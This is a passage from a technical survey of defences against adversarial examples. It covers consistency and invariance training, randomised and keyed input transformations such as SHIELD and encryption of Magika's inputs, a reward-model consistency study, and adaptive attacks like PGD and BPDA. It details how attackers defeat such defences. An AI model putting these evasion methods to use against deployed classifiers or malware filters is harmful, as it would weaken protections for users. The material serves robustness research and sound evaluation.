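Addepalli, B.S. and colleagues (2020) tried a strong penalty of this kind in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*. Of the published training methods covered here, theirs is closest to the first half of the defence because it combines random jitter of pixel values, quantization and a consistency loss.

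A computer usually stores each pixel value as eight bits. The highest bits give a coarse version of the picture, and the lowest bits add fine detail. Addepalli and colleagues argue that people rely mainly on the coarse version, while adversarial perturbations make the fine detail conflict with it. So they train the network to give similar outputs for a picture and a coarse copy of it.

For CIFAR-10, they make the copy as follows:

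1. Add random noise, drawn uniformly between −8 and 8, to each value.
2. Round the result down to a multiple of 32.
3. Add 16, which puts the value in the middle of its interval, and clip anything outside the range from 0 to 255.

In the general version, the rounding step is $2^k$, the noise lies between $-2^{k-2}$ and $2^{k-2}$, and the final shift is $2^{k-1}$. The CIFAR-10 settings correspond to $k=5$.

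The cat's red value in the earlier sections was 120. The noise moves it to between 112 and 128, which rounds down to 96, so the copy has the value 112. If an attacker raises the red value to 128, the noise moves it to between 120 and 136, and the copy has 112 or 144 with equal probability. Noise covering a full rounding step would cancel the rounding on average. The noise here covers only half a step, so it softens the threshold but doesn't cancel the rounding. If pixel values are spread evenly, the root-mean-square difference between the copy and the original is about 10 levels per value, slightly more than the attacker's usual budget of 8.

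The training loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\lVert g(x) - g(q(x))\rVert_2^2,$$

where $q(x)$ is the coarse copy and $g$ gives the network's logits, the scores that it converts into class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, λ starts at 1 and grows ninefold after every 25 passes through the training data, so it ends at 729. The low starting value helps the network learn to classify before the penalty becomes severe.

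At inference, the trained network receives the original picture without noise or rounding. PGD can therefore compute its gradients normally, and the results show the effect of invariance training alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 for the same type of network. The attack has a budget of 8/255 and takes 1,000 steps.

| Training method | Clean pictures | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
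| Ordinary | 92.3 | 0.0 |
| Consistency with rounding only | 82.6 | 30.1 |
| Consistency with noise only | 82.6 | 31.9 |
| Consistency with noise, then rounding | 82.4 | 34.4 |
| Adversarial training | 82.7 | 47.0 |

An improvement from 0 to 34.4% is substantial for a method that never trains on adversarial examples. The method also took only 69 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 258 for adversarial training. But at nearly the same accuracy on clean pictures, adversarial training protected another 12.6% of the test set. On ImageNet, adversarial training was more accurate on clean pictures and kept 19.1% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 12.8% for this method.

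Consistency with noise alone accounted for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10, giving 31.9% accuracy under attack. Adding rounding raised this by only 2.5 points. Increasing the penalty λ fifteenfold each time instead of ninefold raised accuracy under attack to 40.6% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 75.3%. Even faster growth didn't improve accuracy under attack, which stayed at roughly 40%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell to roughly 70%.

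Addepalli and colleagues also argue theoretically that minimising their loss is equivalent to minimising the network's local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the output can change near a picture. However, their formula averages the rate of change over random coarse copies instead of taking the maximum over all directions. The argument doesn't establish protection against perturbations chosen by an attacker, so the case for the method depends on its results against attacks.

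Those attacks were fairly thorough for 2020. On 1,000 pictures, one 50-step run of PGD reduced accuracy to 35.6%. Accuracy fell to 34.9% when the attack was repeated from 1,000 random starting points and a picture counted as correct only if the classifier got it right in every run. Addepalli and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks that maximised the consistency loss or searched for pictures close to their coarse copies. The strongest of these reduced accuracy to 34.41%, compared with 34.68% for ordinary PGD with the same number of steps. A gradient-free attack reduced it only to 70.5%, but ran for just five iterations, so this result is only weak evidence of robustness.

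Repeated starts matter because a single run of PGD can overstate a classifier's robustness. This happened with one variant, which summed the absolute differences between logits instead of the squared differences and made useful gradients harder to find. Its accuracy was 92.1% on clean pictures and 35.9% under PGD with 1,000 steps, both higher than the main method's. But on 1,000 pictures, 100 random restarts reduced its accuracy under a 500-step attack from 37.5% to 24.8%.

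Addepalli and colleagues also compared random and chosen perturbations on the network trained with the main method. They drew 100,000 random perturbations within the budget around each of 1,000 pictures, and the network classified 79.8% of the results correctly, only slightly below its accuracy on clean pictures. Perturbations chosen by PGD within the same budget reduced accuracy to about 35%.

### Training on the worst copy

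A developer can replace the random draw with a search, so that the network trains on the transformation that it handles worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} L(\theta, t(x), y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of permitted transformations. This is adversarial training with transformations in place of pixel perturbations. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that random augmentation gave relatively little robustness to rotations and shifts chosen by an attacker. They improved robustness significantly by using worst-case training and combining the outputs for several transformed copies of the input at inference.

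Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a consistency loss to the search. For each training picture, they tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift and selected the worst as $x'$. They then minimised

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)\big).$$

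To test the networks, they applied 775 combinations of rotation (up to 30 degrees) and shift (up to 3 pixels) to every picture. A picture counted as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows, in per cent.

| Training method | Clean pictures | Worst of 775 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips and shifts | 92.1 | 9.5 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 89.9 | 58.3 |
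| Random copies with consistency loss | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| Worst of ten copies | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| Worst of ten copies with consistency loss | 90.4 | 77.5 |

Adding the consistency loss to the worst-of-ten method reduced its error from 28.8% to 22.5%. Training on random copies with a consistency loss, which requires no search, did slightly better than training on the worst of ten copies without the loss.

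Random copies work much better here than against pixel perturbations because rotations and shifts have only three parameters, an angle and two distances. A few thousand draws will come close to almost any permitted combination, but no comparable coverage is possible for changes to individual pixels. When Yang and colleagues repeated some of the tests with about 7,500 combinations, accuracy fell only slightly, so few failures lay between the points of the original grid.

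This kind of invariance can also be built into the network. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied networks whose internal features rotate along with the picture, and found them significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than ordinary networks. Such networks still need suitable training. In the CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues, a network of this type classified all 775 versions correctly for only 16.9% of pictures after training with flips and shifts, and for 71.6% after training with random rotations too.

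None of these results on rotations and shifts measures robustness to pixel perturbations. For that, the developer has to search within the perturbation budget. A method called TRADES does this with a consistency loss, by choosing the perturbation that changes the output most:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta)\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

This is very close to stability training. The main difference is that the altered copy is the worst one the attack can find, rather than one made with random noise.

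For its multi-crop network, *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* combines adversarial training with transformations in one objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 95.7% on MNIST and from 92.75% to 93.85% on a restricted version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 3.7 points according to the abstract but 4.7 according to the results table, where accuracy rose from 49.7% to 54.4%. Those CIFAR-10 results are for a seven-step attack. With 20 steps, the improved network's accuracy was 50.3%.

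In the same experiments, the crops contributed little by themselves. A CIFAR-10 network trained on crops without adversarial examples was 13.0% accurate under PGD and 0.0% under the basic iterative method, a closely related attack. On MNIST, adversarial training that attacked each crop separately gave 93.4% accuracy, almost the same as without crops. The improvement appeared only when the developers trained against perturbations that worked on all the crops together. Averaging the outputs at inference added little, since the network was already 52.6% to 54.1% accurate on individual CIFAR-10 crops.

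### When more invariance makes pixel attacks easier

Invariance to a transformation can also lower robustness to small pixel changes, because it may prevent the network from using its most reliable evidence. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) study this in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, using two classes of one picture each. Both pictures are plain grey except for a single dot, white in one class and black in the other.

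Suppose the pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and the dot is 100 levels lighter or darker than the background. A linear classifier can classify them by the dot's pixel alone. An attacker must then change that pixel by more than 100 levels, and a change that large is easy to see.

The classifier must now ignore all circular shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge return on the opposite side. A linear classifier can do this only by giving every pixel the same weight, so its answer depends only on average brightness. The white dot adds 100 levels to the sum of the pixel values. An attacker can cancel this by darkening 101 of the 1,024 pixels by one level each, which nobody would notice.

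Small jitter has the same effect, but milder. If the training pictures move by up to two pixels in each direction, the dot can appear in 25 places. The linear classifier with the largest margin gives those 25 pixels equal weight and ignores the rest. To cancel the white dot, an attacker must darken each of the 25 pixels by just over 4 levels. The common budget of 8 levels allows this, but would be far too small against the classifier trained without jitter.

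A nonlinear network could in principle detect one unusually bright pixel and ignore slight darkening elsewhere. However, Singla and colleagues use results about infinitely wide networks to show that training leads to linear boundaries in some simple cases. From this they prove that shift-invariant networks have adversarial examples in the two-dot problem. They also report that shift invariance reduced robustness in experiments with real datasets and realistic networks.

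*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a similar conflict for rotations combined with shifts. In its artificial two-class task, one strong feature predicts the label well, and many weak features each predict it slightly. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, where the classifier may confuse it with the weak features. A classifier can resist the shift by ignoring all 49 positions and relying on the weak features elsewhere, but small changes to many of those features can then reverse its answer. If it relies on the strong feature, it can withstand small pixel changes but not the shift.

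Both proofs concern very simple pictures in which one small detail carries most of the useful information. Photographs usually contain many useful details, so the conflict may be weaker there. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* found that adding rotations of up to 4 degrees to adversarial training improved accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, while rotations of up to 30 degrees had little effect. The danger therefore seems greatest when a developer trains for invariance to large transformations and doesn't train against pixel perturbations.

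A developer can check for the problem by running PGD on the network before and after invariance training, with the inference-time transformation switched off. If accuracy under attack is lower after training, the random transformation must more than offset that loss to provide a net benefit.

### Training reward models on paraphrases

The same losses work for text, where paraphrasing takes the place of shifting or rounding. *reWordBench* trains a reward model to predict quality scores $s$ for responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Another language model writes a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of each response, and the training minimises

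$$\big(RM(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha$ set to 10. For comparison, *reWordBench* also tests ordinary augmentation, which trains the model to give the paraphrase the score $s$ as well.

The test measures how often the model prefers the better of two responses, before and after 28 kinds of transformation. These include paraphrases, typos, added punctuation and changes to the format of mathematical answers. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the transformations that apply to each category.

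| Category | Standard, original text | Standard, transformed | Consistency, original text | Consistency, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Consistency training improved accuracy on transformed text in three of the four categories, by 3.2 to 4.3 points, but reduced accuracy on the original text in all four. In the Safety category, accuracy on transformed text also fell, although the gap between original and transformed text narrowed. The proposed explanation is that the training data contained no examples specifically about safety. In the other three categories, augmentation improved accuracy on transformed text less than consistency training did.

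The invariance generalized further than it did in the experiments by Laermann and colleagues. Although the model trained only on paraphrases, its accuracy loss on other transformations fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points in the Chat category and from 21.9 to 16.6 points in the Reasoning category. Its loss on paraphrases rose slightly in the Reasoning category.

These figures don't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker. The transformations are the same for every model, and people designed them by hand without optimising them against any particular one. *reWordBench* predicts that transformations learned for a specific target would do more damage.

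In a second experiment, a language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. This tends to select responses that the reward model overrates, although the language model did not write them to be overrated. Another language model judged the selected responses and preferred those chosen with the consistency-trained reward model to those chosen with the standard one in up to 59% of cases. Choosing among 64 responses is a mild test of the reward model, since an attacker who optimised the wording of a response against it would search much harder.

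## Transforming inputs at inference, and differently from training

Once the network is trained, the developer has to decide what the deployed system does to each incoming picture. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a transformation $t_i$ at random, such as a new size and position for the picture.
2. Apply it to the incoming picture $x$.
3. Run the network on the result and store the class probabilities $F(t_i(x))$.
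4. Repeat until there are $n$ sets of probabilities.
5. Combine them into one answer, by majority vote or by averaging:

$$\bar{F}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(t_i(x))$$

A vote and an average can disagree. Suppose two draws each give "tabby cat" a probability of 55% and "desktop computer" 45%, while a third gives them 2% and 98%. The vote returns the cat, but the average favours the computer with 63%. (The effect of voting on robustness is covered in "Checking whether the protection comes from missing invariance".)

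### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, applied this procedure to ImageNet networks that normally take pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. Their system resizes each picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 and fills the rest with zeros. A picture of width $r$ fits into the frame in $(332-r)^2$ positions, so the number of possible patterns is

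$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2 = 12{,}528.$$

The method needs no retraining, and the two added steps take very little time. However, the larger frame has 23% more pixels, and a convolutional network's computation grows roughly in proportion. Each further draw requires another run of the network. For a 2017 contest at NIPS, a machine learning conference, Xie and colleagues averaged the network's outputs over 30 draws per picture, which takes about 37 times the computation of a single run on the original picture.

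Clean accuracy fell only slightly. With a single draw, it was between 97.3% and 99.3% on 5,000 pictures that all the tested networks had classified correctly beforehand. Accuracy on these pictures could only fall, because it started at 100%. On an ordinary test set, the transformation would also correct a few mistakes, so the net loss would probably be smaller.

Protection depended heavily on how the attacker prepared. The table gives Inception-v3's percentage accuracy on such pictures. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. The fast gradient sign method here has a perturbation budget of 10.

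| Patterns the attacker prepared for | Carlini–Wagner | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 52.4 |
| One (original size, centred) | 97.4 | 51.8 |
| 21 sizes and positions | 62.9 | 32.8 |

The high figures for Carlini–Wagner are less impressive than they look, because the attack minimises its perturbation and so produces images that only just fool the network. Almost any disturbance can undo them. The cruder one-step attack still worked much more often after the transformation.

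Xie and colleagues argued that attacking all 12,528 patterns at once was computationally impossible. But accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack fell by a third when the attack was prepared for only 21 of them. White-box attacks later defeated the defence (see "What adaptive attacks have found").

In the NIPS contest, a defence that randomly resized and padded images before passing them to an adversarially trained network scored 0.924, while an adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) lists the entry in second place. The contest tested every defence on the same adversarial images, so the score doesn't measure resistance to an attack designed for this defence.

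### Four ways to differ from training

"Different transformations at inference" can mean four things, each of which leaves the attacker with different knowledge.

| At inference, the system uses | What the attacker can still know | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| New random draws from the training distribution | The distribution, but not the next draw | Usually the highest, because the network has trained on similar pictures |
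| The same kind of transformation at other strengths | The kind, and the range of strengths if the design leaks | Falls as the strength moves away from those in training |
| A kind of transformation absent from training | Nothing about it from the training procedure, but everything if the design leaks | Can fall steeply |
| A transformation fixed by a secret key, or changed over time | The method, but not the current key | Depends on how much of the picture's structure survives |

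Drawing new transformations from the training distribution is the safest choice for clean accuracy, but it may add little protection. Xie and colleagues also tried random changes of brightness, saturation, hue and contrast, in the same ranges used in the networks' original training. Each change lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. However, against a Carlini–Wagner attack that ignored the defence, Inception-v3 had only 34.5% accuracy with random brightness, compared with 96.9% with resizing and padding. This is consistent with a network gaining little from a transformation that it has learned to ignore, but the low accuracy could also be because changing the brightness leaves the perturbation intact. A defender can make the distribution much broader, as in the defence BaRT (also covered in "What adaptive attacks have found").

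Applying a stronger transformation at inference than in training disrupts the attack more but lowers clean accuracy. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) measured this for JPEG compression, using a network that had not trained on heavily compressed pictures. Its clean accuracy was 75.6% without compression, 74.2% at quality 80 and 67.7% at quality 20. Under a fast gradient sign attack that had a budget of 4 and ignored the compression, its accuracy was 46.7% at quality 80 and 55.8% at quality 20. Networks retrained at a single quality each performed best on pictures compressed at that quality.

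An attacker must guess what the system will do when it uses an unfamiliar kind of transformation. The guess need not be exact, since Arnab and colleagues found that attacks prepared for random greyscale also worked well against blur and colour jitter. The network must also classify pictures unlike any it has trained on. Developers usually solve that problem by retraining the network with the transformation, which means the transformation is no longer absent from training.

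### What training on transformed pictures adds

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* tests the same transformations with and without such retraining. One of them, total variance minimisation, keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the smoothest picture that fits them. Another, image quilting, assembles a new picture from a database of a million small patches of clean photographs. The paper also tests averaging the outputs for 30 random crops, each enlarged to full size.

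The first experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on crops but not on rebuilt pictures. Its accuracy on clean pictures, without any transformation, was 76%. The attacker had the network's weights but didn't know about the transformations. Under attack, the system classified 40–60% of pictures correctly with crops, and 30–40% with either method of rebuilding. Quilting also severely reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

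The paper then retrained the network on transformed pictures but still aimed the attacks at the original network. With quilting, accuracy was now 70% on clean pictures and 64–66% under four kinds of attack. Training on quilted pictures seemed to nearly double the protection.

However, the attack now had to work on a network with different weights as well as survive quilting. When the attacker computed new perturbations on the retrained network, still without knowing about the transformation, accuracy with quilting fell to 31–40%, about the same as without retraining. Accuracy was 31–48% with total variance minimisation and 41–50% with crops. The experiments differ in some details, such as how the system chose its patches, so small differences between their results mean little.

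For quilting, retraining clearly improved clean accuracy, but most of the apparent gain in robustness arose because the attacker lacked the new weights. White-box attacks that accounted for the transformation later defeated this defence too.

### SHIELD and its re-evaluation

In SHIELD, the transformations used in training and at inference match only in part. Das and colleagues retrained four copies of a trained ResNet-50, each on pictures compressed at a different JPEG quality (20, 40, 60 or 80). At inference, the system divides each picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and compresses each block at one of these qualities, chosen at random. The four networks then vote on the picture's class. Each network therefore classifies pictures that mix the four qualities, although it trained only on pictures compressed evenly at one of them.

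On the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, SHIELD lowered clean accuracy from 75.6% to 72.1%. Under an iterative attack with a budget of 4, accuracy was 65.6% with SHIELD and 7.5% without a defence. The attacker computed the adversarial pictures on the original network and didn't know about the compression.

Compressing all 50,000 pictures took 150 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds each, so running the four networks takes most of the time. Das and colleagues compared SHIELD's four networks with ensembles of eight, trained at qualities from 20 to 90. The eight-network ensembles had a clean accuracy of 73.5% with one vote per network and 73.9% when every network voted on every quality, for 64 votes in all. Against the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 8, accuracy was 48.6% with SHIELD's four votes and 49.8% with 64. Increasing the votes from four to 64 therefore raised accuracy by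 less than two points in either test.

The random patchwork seems hard to attack, since a picture of 299 by 299 pixels has about 1,400 blocks and therefore about $4^{1400}$ possible versions. But Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, showed that an attacker can largely ignore the patchwork. They compressed the whole picture evenly at each of the four qualities, ran all four networks on each version, and averaged the 16 sets of logits:

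$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\ \sum_{q\in\{20,40,60,80\}} f_m\big(\mathrm{JPEG}(x,q)\big)$$

Here $f_m$ gives the logits of network $m$. The attack replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation and ran PGD on the whole expression for 20 steps with a budget of 16. The goal was to make the system return the label it had ranked least likely.

They also varied what the attacker knew. The table gives SHIELD's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

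| What the attacker knows | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3 |
| The type of network only | 38.1 |
| Also the defence and its settings, but no weights | 21.4 |
| Also the weights of one of the four networks | 20.3 |
| Everything | 1.7 |

In the third row, the attacker trained four networks of their own on compressed pictures and attacked those. When the attacker used only one such network, SHIELD's accuracy was 30.3%. Knowing about the compression helped the attacker substantially, and knowing all the weights removed nearly all the remaining protection. These figures are upper limits on accuracy, since the attack aimed for one specific wrong label rather than any wrong label.

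With full knowledge, the attacker obtained the chosen label for 64.3% of the pictures. Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the four networks were too similar because they all started from the same weights. When they trained four networks from scratch, the attacker's success rate fell to 48.9%. The change made it harder for the attacker to force a particular label but hardly improved accuracy, which was still only 2.2%.

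The six people who re-evaluated SHIELD, five of whom had also developed it, found an error in the original tests. The published code cropped every picture to its centre during evaluation, which developers normally do only in training, and the attacks had not allowed for this. Cornelius noticed that his adversarial pictures failed against the published code but worked against another implementation with the same weights and compression. Once he disabled the crop, they worked against the published code too. Cornelius and colleagues conclude that the crop had contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness. It had accidentally acted as a secret transformation, which stopped giving protection once someone inspected the code.

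### Hiding the transformation

The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A design can leak through source code, former employees or captured hardware, and replacing it is expensive, whereas a key is a short piece of data that its owner can change.

Cornelius and colleagues raise a serious objection to any defence that depends on a secret choice of transformation. They point out that there are few enough known defences for an attacker to try them all. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* uses Kerckhoffs's principle to criticise other defences, yet its own gray-box tests hide the transformation from the attacker.

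Rakin, He and colleagues (2018) deliberately relied on this kind of secrecy in *Blind Pre-Processing*. Their system passes each picture through a layer that rescales the pixel values with a smooth curve (the tanh function), sometimes normalises them, and rounds them to 15 levels. They propose building the layer into hardware that disguises its function and works only with a key. The attacker may know the network's weights, gradients and training procedure, but can't inspect the layer or query it without the key.

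They estimate that even a simple circuit for handwritten digits would have about $9\times10^{77}$ possible keys. But under their threat model, the attacker also has the training data from before and after the layer processes it, which may make the key unnecessary. In the CIFAR-10 version, tanh and rounding act on each pixel value separately, so an attacker could record the output for each of the 256 possible values and reproduce the layer with a lookup table.

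Their results also suggest that their attacks were too weak. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they report 95.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 without adversarial training. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, to which any fixed classifier always gives the same answer. Accuracy under a competent attack could therefore be no higher than about 10%. On CIFAR-10, normalisation reduced clean accuracy from 93.7% to 79.3%, so the designers used only tanh and rounding there.

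### Transformations with a key

Keyed defences meet the objection more directly by publishing the method and keeping only the key secret. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes such a defence and claims that it works in black-box and gray-box settings. In the related design of *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), the attacker knows the training data and the architecture but not the key, which the defender uses in both training and testing. According to the paper, keyed methods lose accuracy because they discard useful data, and it tries to compensate by combining several differently keyed versions.

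*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) divides each picture into small blocks, uses a secret key to transform the values in each block, and puts the blocks back in their original positions. The network trains on pictures transformed with the same key. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) describes a version in which the key generates a zero or a one for each value in a block, and the system inverts the values marked with a one.

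If the key marks the cat's red value of 120 for inversion, the network receives 255 − 120 = 135. An attacker who raises the original value to 128 lowers the network's input to 127. The perturbation keeps its full size but acts in the opposite direction. An attacker who has the network's weights but not the key can work out which way to push each value the network receives, but will push the inverted ones the wrong way. In a linear model with half the values inverted, the changes that help the attack and those that hinder it roughly cancel.

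A secret key that selects which values in a block to invert is unlikely to protect a network whose weights have leaked. A colour block of 2 by 2 pixels has 12 values, so there are only $2^{12}$ = 4,096 possible selections, however long the key is. An attacker with the weights could try each one on some labelled pictures and see which gives the highest accuracy. Larger blocks have many more possible selections, but a partly correct guess may still improve accuracy, in which case the attacker could search a few values at a time.

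The 2020 paper argues that an attacker learns nothing useful about the model as long as the key stays secret. But *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reports that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier key-based defence, and that the defence is hard to train on datasets as large as ImageNet. It also cites a study showing that cryptographic principles alone are not enough to stop efficient attacks.

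### Whether the key stays secret under queries

An attacker may not need the key at all. With a fixed key $K$, the whole system is a single classifier,

$$G(x) = F(t_K(x)),$$

and the attacker only has to fool $G$. Every query shows how $G$ behaves, whether or not it reveals $K$. A fixed key even makes queries more informative than random draws do, because the same picture always gets the same answer. The attacker can also train an ordinary network on similar data and hope that its adversarial examples fool $G$ too.

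*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of attack on Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail uses Magika to send attachments to suitable malware scanners. Magika's weights were public, and it reads 1,536 bytes from each file, in equal parts from the beginning, middle and end. The attackers made it misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes in each, while keeping the files usable.

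The first defense tested was keeping the byte positions secret. The private model read its three sections from slightly different places, which made attacks prepared on a single substitute model much less successful. But an attacker who trained as many as 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions raised the success rate above 90%. The attacker could do this with less work by querying the private model with test files whose contents were shifted, then using its classifications to narrow down the likely positions before training new substitutes.

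The proposed defence splits the input into blocks of 16 bytes and encrypts each block with a secret key, using one round of the standard cipher AES, before the network reads it. Full AES encryption takes at least ten rounds, but accuracy dropped significantly with more than one. Two rounds probably leave too little structure for the network to learn from, because they spread a change in one byte to all 16 bytes of its block, while a single standard round spreads it to only four. Encryption adds less than a microsecond per file.

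Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacker 512 substitute models, trained with different keys on similar data. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

One round of AES is a very weak cipher. Anyone with a few matching inputs and outputs could recover the key, but here the attacker never sees the encrypted bytes, only the system's response to the file. In the experiment, attacks transferred poorly between models with different keys, but this doesn't show that the key would stay secret from an attacker who sends many carefully chosen files. Nasr and colleagues say that white-box attacks and black-box searches with a large budget can still succeed (see "Facing attackers who can only query the model"). They also suspect that the method works because file types differ so much, and don't know whether it would work on harder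 tasks.

Changing the key regularly would limit how long an attacker could use what they had learned. If attacks transfer poorly between keys, it would also make most files the attacker had already prepared useless. But the network is trained on inputs transformed with one key, so each new key needs a newly trained network, which the attacker can start querying as soon as it is in use.

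## Testing the defence with an adaptive attack

Input transformations often score well because testers used attacks that left out part of the defence, as in the original tests of SHIELD. To judge a robustness claim, a tester has to attack the deployed system with every transformation in place and keep improving the attack until accuracy stops falling.

### Fixing the threat model

The tester should first write down what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim without these limits is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A testable claim might be that a system classifies 60% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels and knows everything except the next random draw.

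Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A fresh random draw meets both conditions, as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. The keyed networks in the previous section meet the first condition less well, because each new key requires training a new network.

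If the system transforms inputs differently at inference than in training, the attacker should know the inference transformations. An attack prepared only for the training transformations shows only how robust the system is while the inference transformations remain secret.

The threat model also shouldn't limit the attacker's computing power too tightly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject limits below several thousand attack steps. They add that slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defence more robust.

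### Running plain PGD for longer

The simplest adaptive attack is PGD run through the whole system, with one new random draw at each step. The tester should try several step sizes and increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. For example, ten steps of half a level can change a pixel value by at most 5 levels, which is too little to reach a limit of 8.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer a numerical test for whether an attack has converged. The test tracks the best loss found so far. If more than 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps, the attack needs more or larger steps.

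They also found a fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks. The code returned the picture from the last step, even if that picture failed to fool the network and an earlier one had succeeded. Returning the best picture from any step fixes this. If the defence is random, the tester should compare pictures over many draws, because a weak picture can fool the network on a single draw by chance.

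### Getting a gradient through rounding

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for transformations such as rounding, which give plain PGD no useful gradient. Software computes a gradient in two passes, one forward from the picture to the loss and one backward from the loss to the picture. The attacker keeps the real transformation $q$ in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth stand-in in the backward pass. The simplest stand-in is the identity, which treats the transformation as if it left the picture unchanged:

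$$\nabla_x L(\theta, q(x), y) \approx \nabla_z L(\theta, z, y)\Big|_{z=q(x)}$$

In other words, the attacker computes the gradient at the transformed picture and applies it to the original.

The cat's red value of 120 rounds to 109 when the system uses eight colour levels. Suppose a higher value would increase the loss. Plain PGD gets a gradient of zero and leaves the value at 120. With BPDA, the attacker raises it to 121, which still rounds to 109, and keeps raising it as long as the gradient points the same way. At the eighth step the value reaches 128, which rounds to 146.

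BPDA's identity approximation is wrong for nearly every pixel, but it works well here because rounding preserves a perturbation on average when pixel values are spread evenly. Random jitter that covers a full rounding step makes the approximation exact on average, so adding it to confuse the attacker makes BPDA more accurate.

The identity approximates the transformation poorly when the transformation erases the changes the attacker wants to make. On MNIST, most values are so far from the rounding threshold that a small change has no effect, but an attacker who uses the identity can't detect this. JPEG compression erases most faint, fine patterns, so an attacker who uses the identity may waste much of the budget on them, as Arnab and colleagues' attack on JPEG probably did. A smooth approximation of the rounding, like the one Cornelius and colleagues used against SHIELD, should work better.

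The identity also fails when a transformation moves parts of the picture, because it assigns one pixel's gradient to another. Shifts, rotations and rescalings need no stand-in because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, so software can compute the gradient directly. Some published code for more complicated distortions doesn't allow this. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) describes attacks that used the identity for a swirl, which twists the picture around a point, so those attacks may have been weaker than they could have been.

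A tester can check a stand-in by moving many pictures a small step in the direction it gives and measuring how often the real loss rises. If the transformation rounds values, the step must be large enough for some of them to cross a rounding threshold.

The stand-in should replace the transformation only in the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using it in both passes made attacks many times less effective, and in one case completely ineffective. An attacker who uses it in both passes, as Zhang and Liang did when they tested randomised discretization, is optimising against a different system from the one deployed. Even when attackers use BPDA correctly, they often need more steps than usual because each gradient is slightly wrong.

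### Averaging over random draws

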